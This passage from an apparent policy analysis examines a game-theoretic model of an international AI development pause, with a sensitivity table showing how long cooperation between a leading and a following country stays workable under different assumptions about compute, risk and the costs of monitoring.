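The game also assumes lower risks than the simulations. If both countries race from the start, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent in the game and 80 percent in the simulations. At 80 percent, the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. A less dangerous scenario does not solve the problem, because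 countries that fear a race less will also give up less to avoid one.

| Change to the main example | When cooperation is workable |
|---|---|
| None | Through month 18.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | Through month 19.1 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Through month 10.9 |
| The leader's own breakout gets faster too, and 12 months' progress is decisive | Through month 12.4 |
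| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | Through month 10.8 |
| The follower has equal compute but is six months behind | Never |
| Risks from the 75% scenario | Months 6.1 to 10.4 |
| Risks from a 25% scenario | Through month 0.1 |

These changes clearly alter the date, but the window for responding still shrinks. In every variation on how similar the countries are, if they have any time to respond at the start, they have less after two years. This follows directly from the assumption that compute keeps growing while capability stands still. Whether similar rivals have less time depends on how they are similar. Closer compute shortens the time the follower needs to catch up, but a more equal split of control in a race can make an agreement last longer.

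It is less certain that being overtaken during a pause would be decisive. In Gan's calibration, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for a military or cyber attack. If all that matters is who finishes first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the response window does not limit how long the agreement could hold.

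The model also assumes that every finding is public and true. Real monitors would raise false alarms, and a single false alarm could lead a government to resume its programme and so restart the race.

Finally, the model's cost of monitoring covers only resources and omits the exposure of secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. With Gan's payoffs, cooperation becomes impossible from the first day once the cost of monitoring is 74 percent above the baseline. A government that feared losing its best algorithms or revealing the locations of its military data centres could easily value that loss at more than the cost of the inspections, which would push the total past this threshold.
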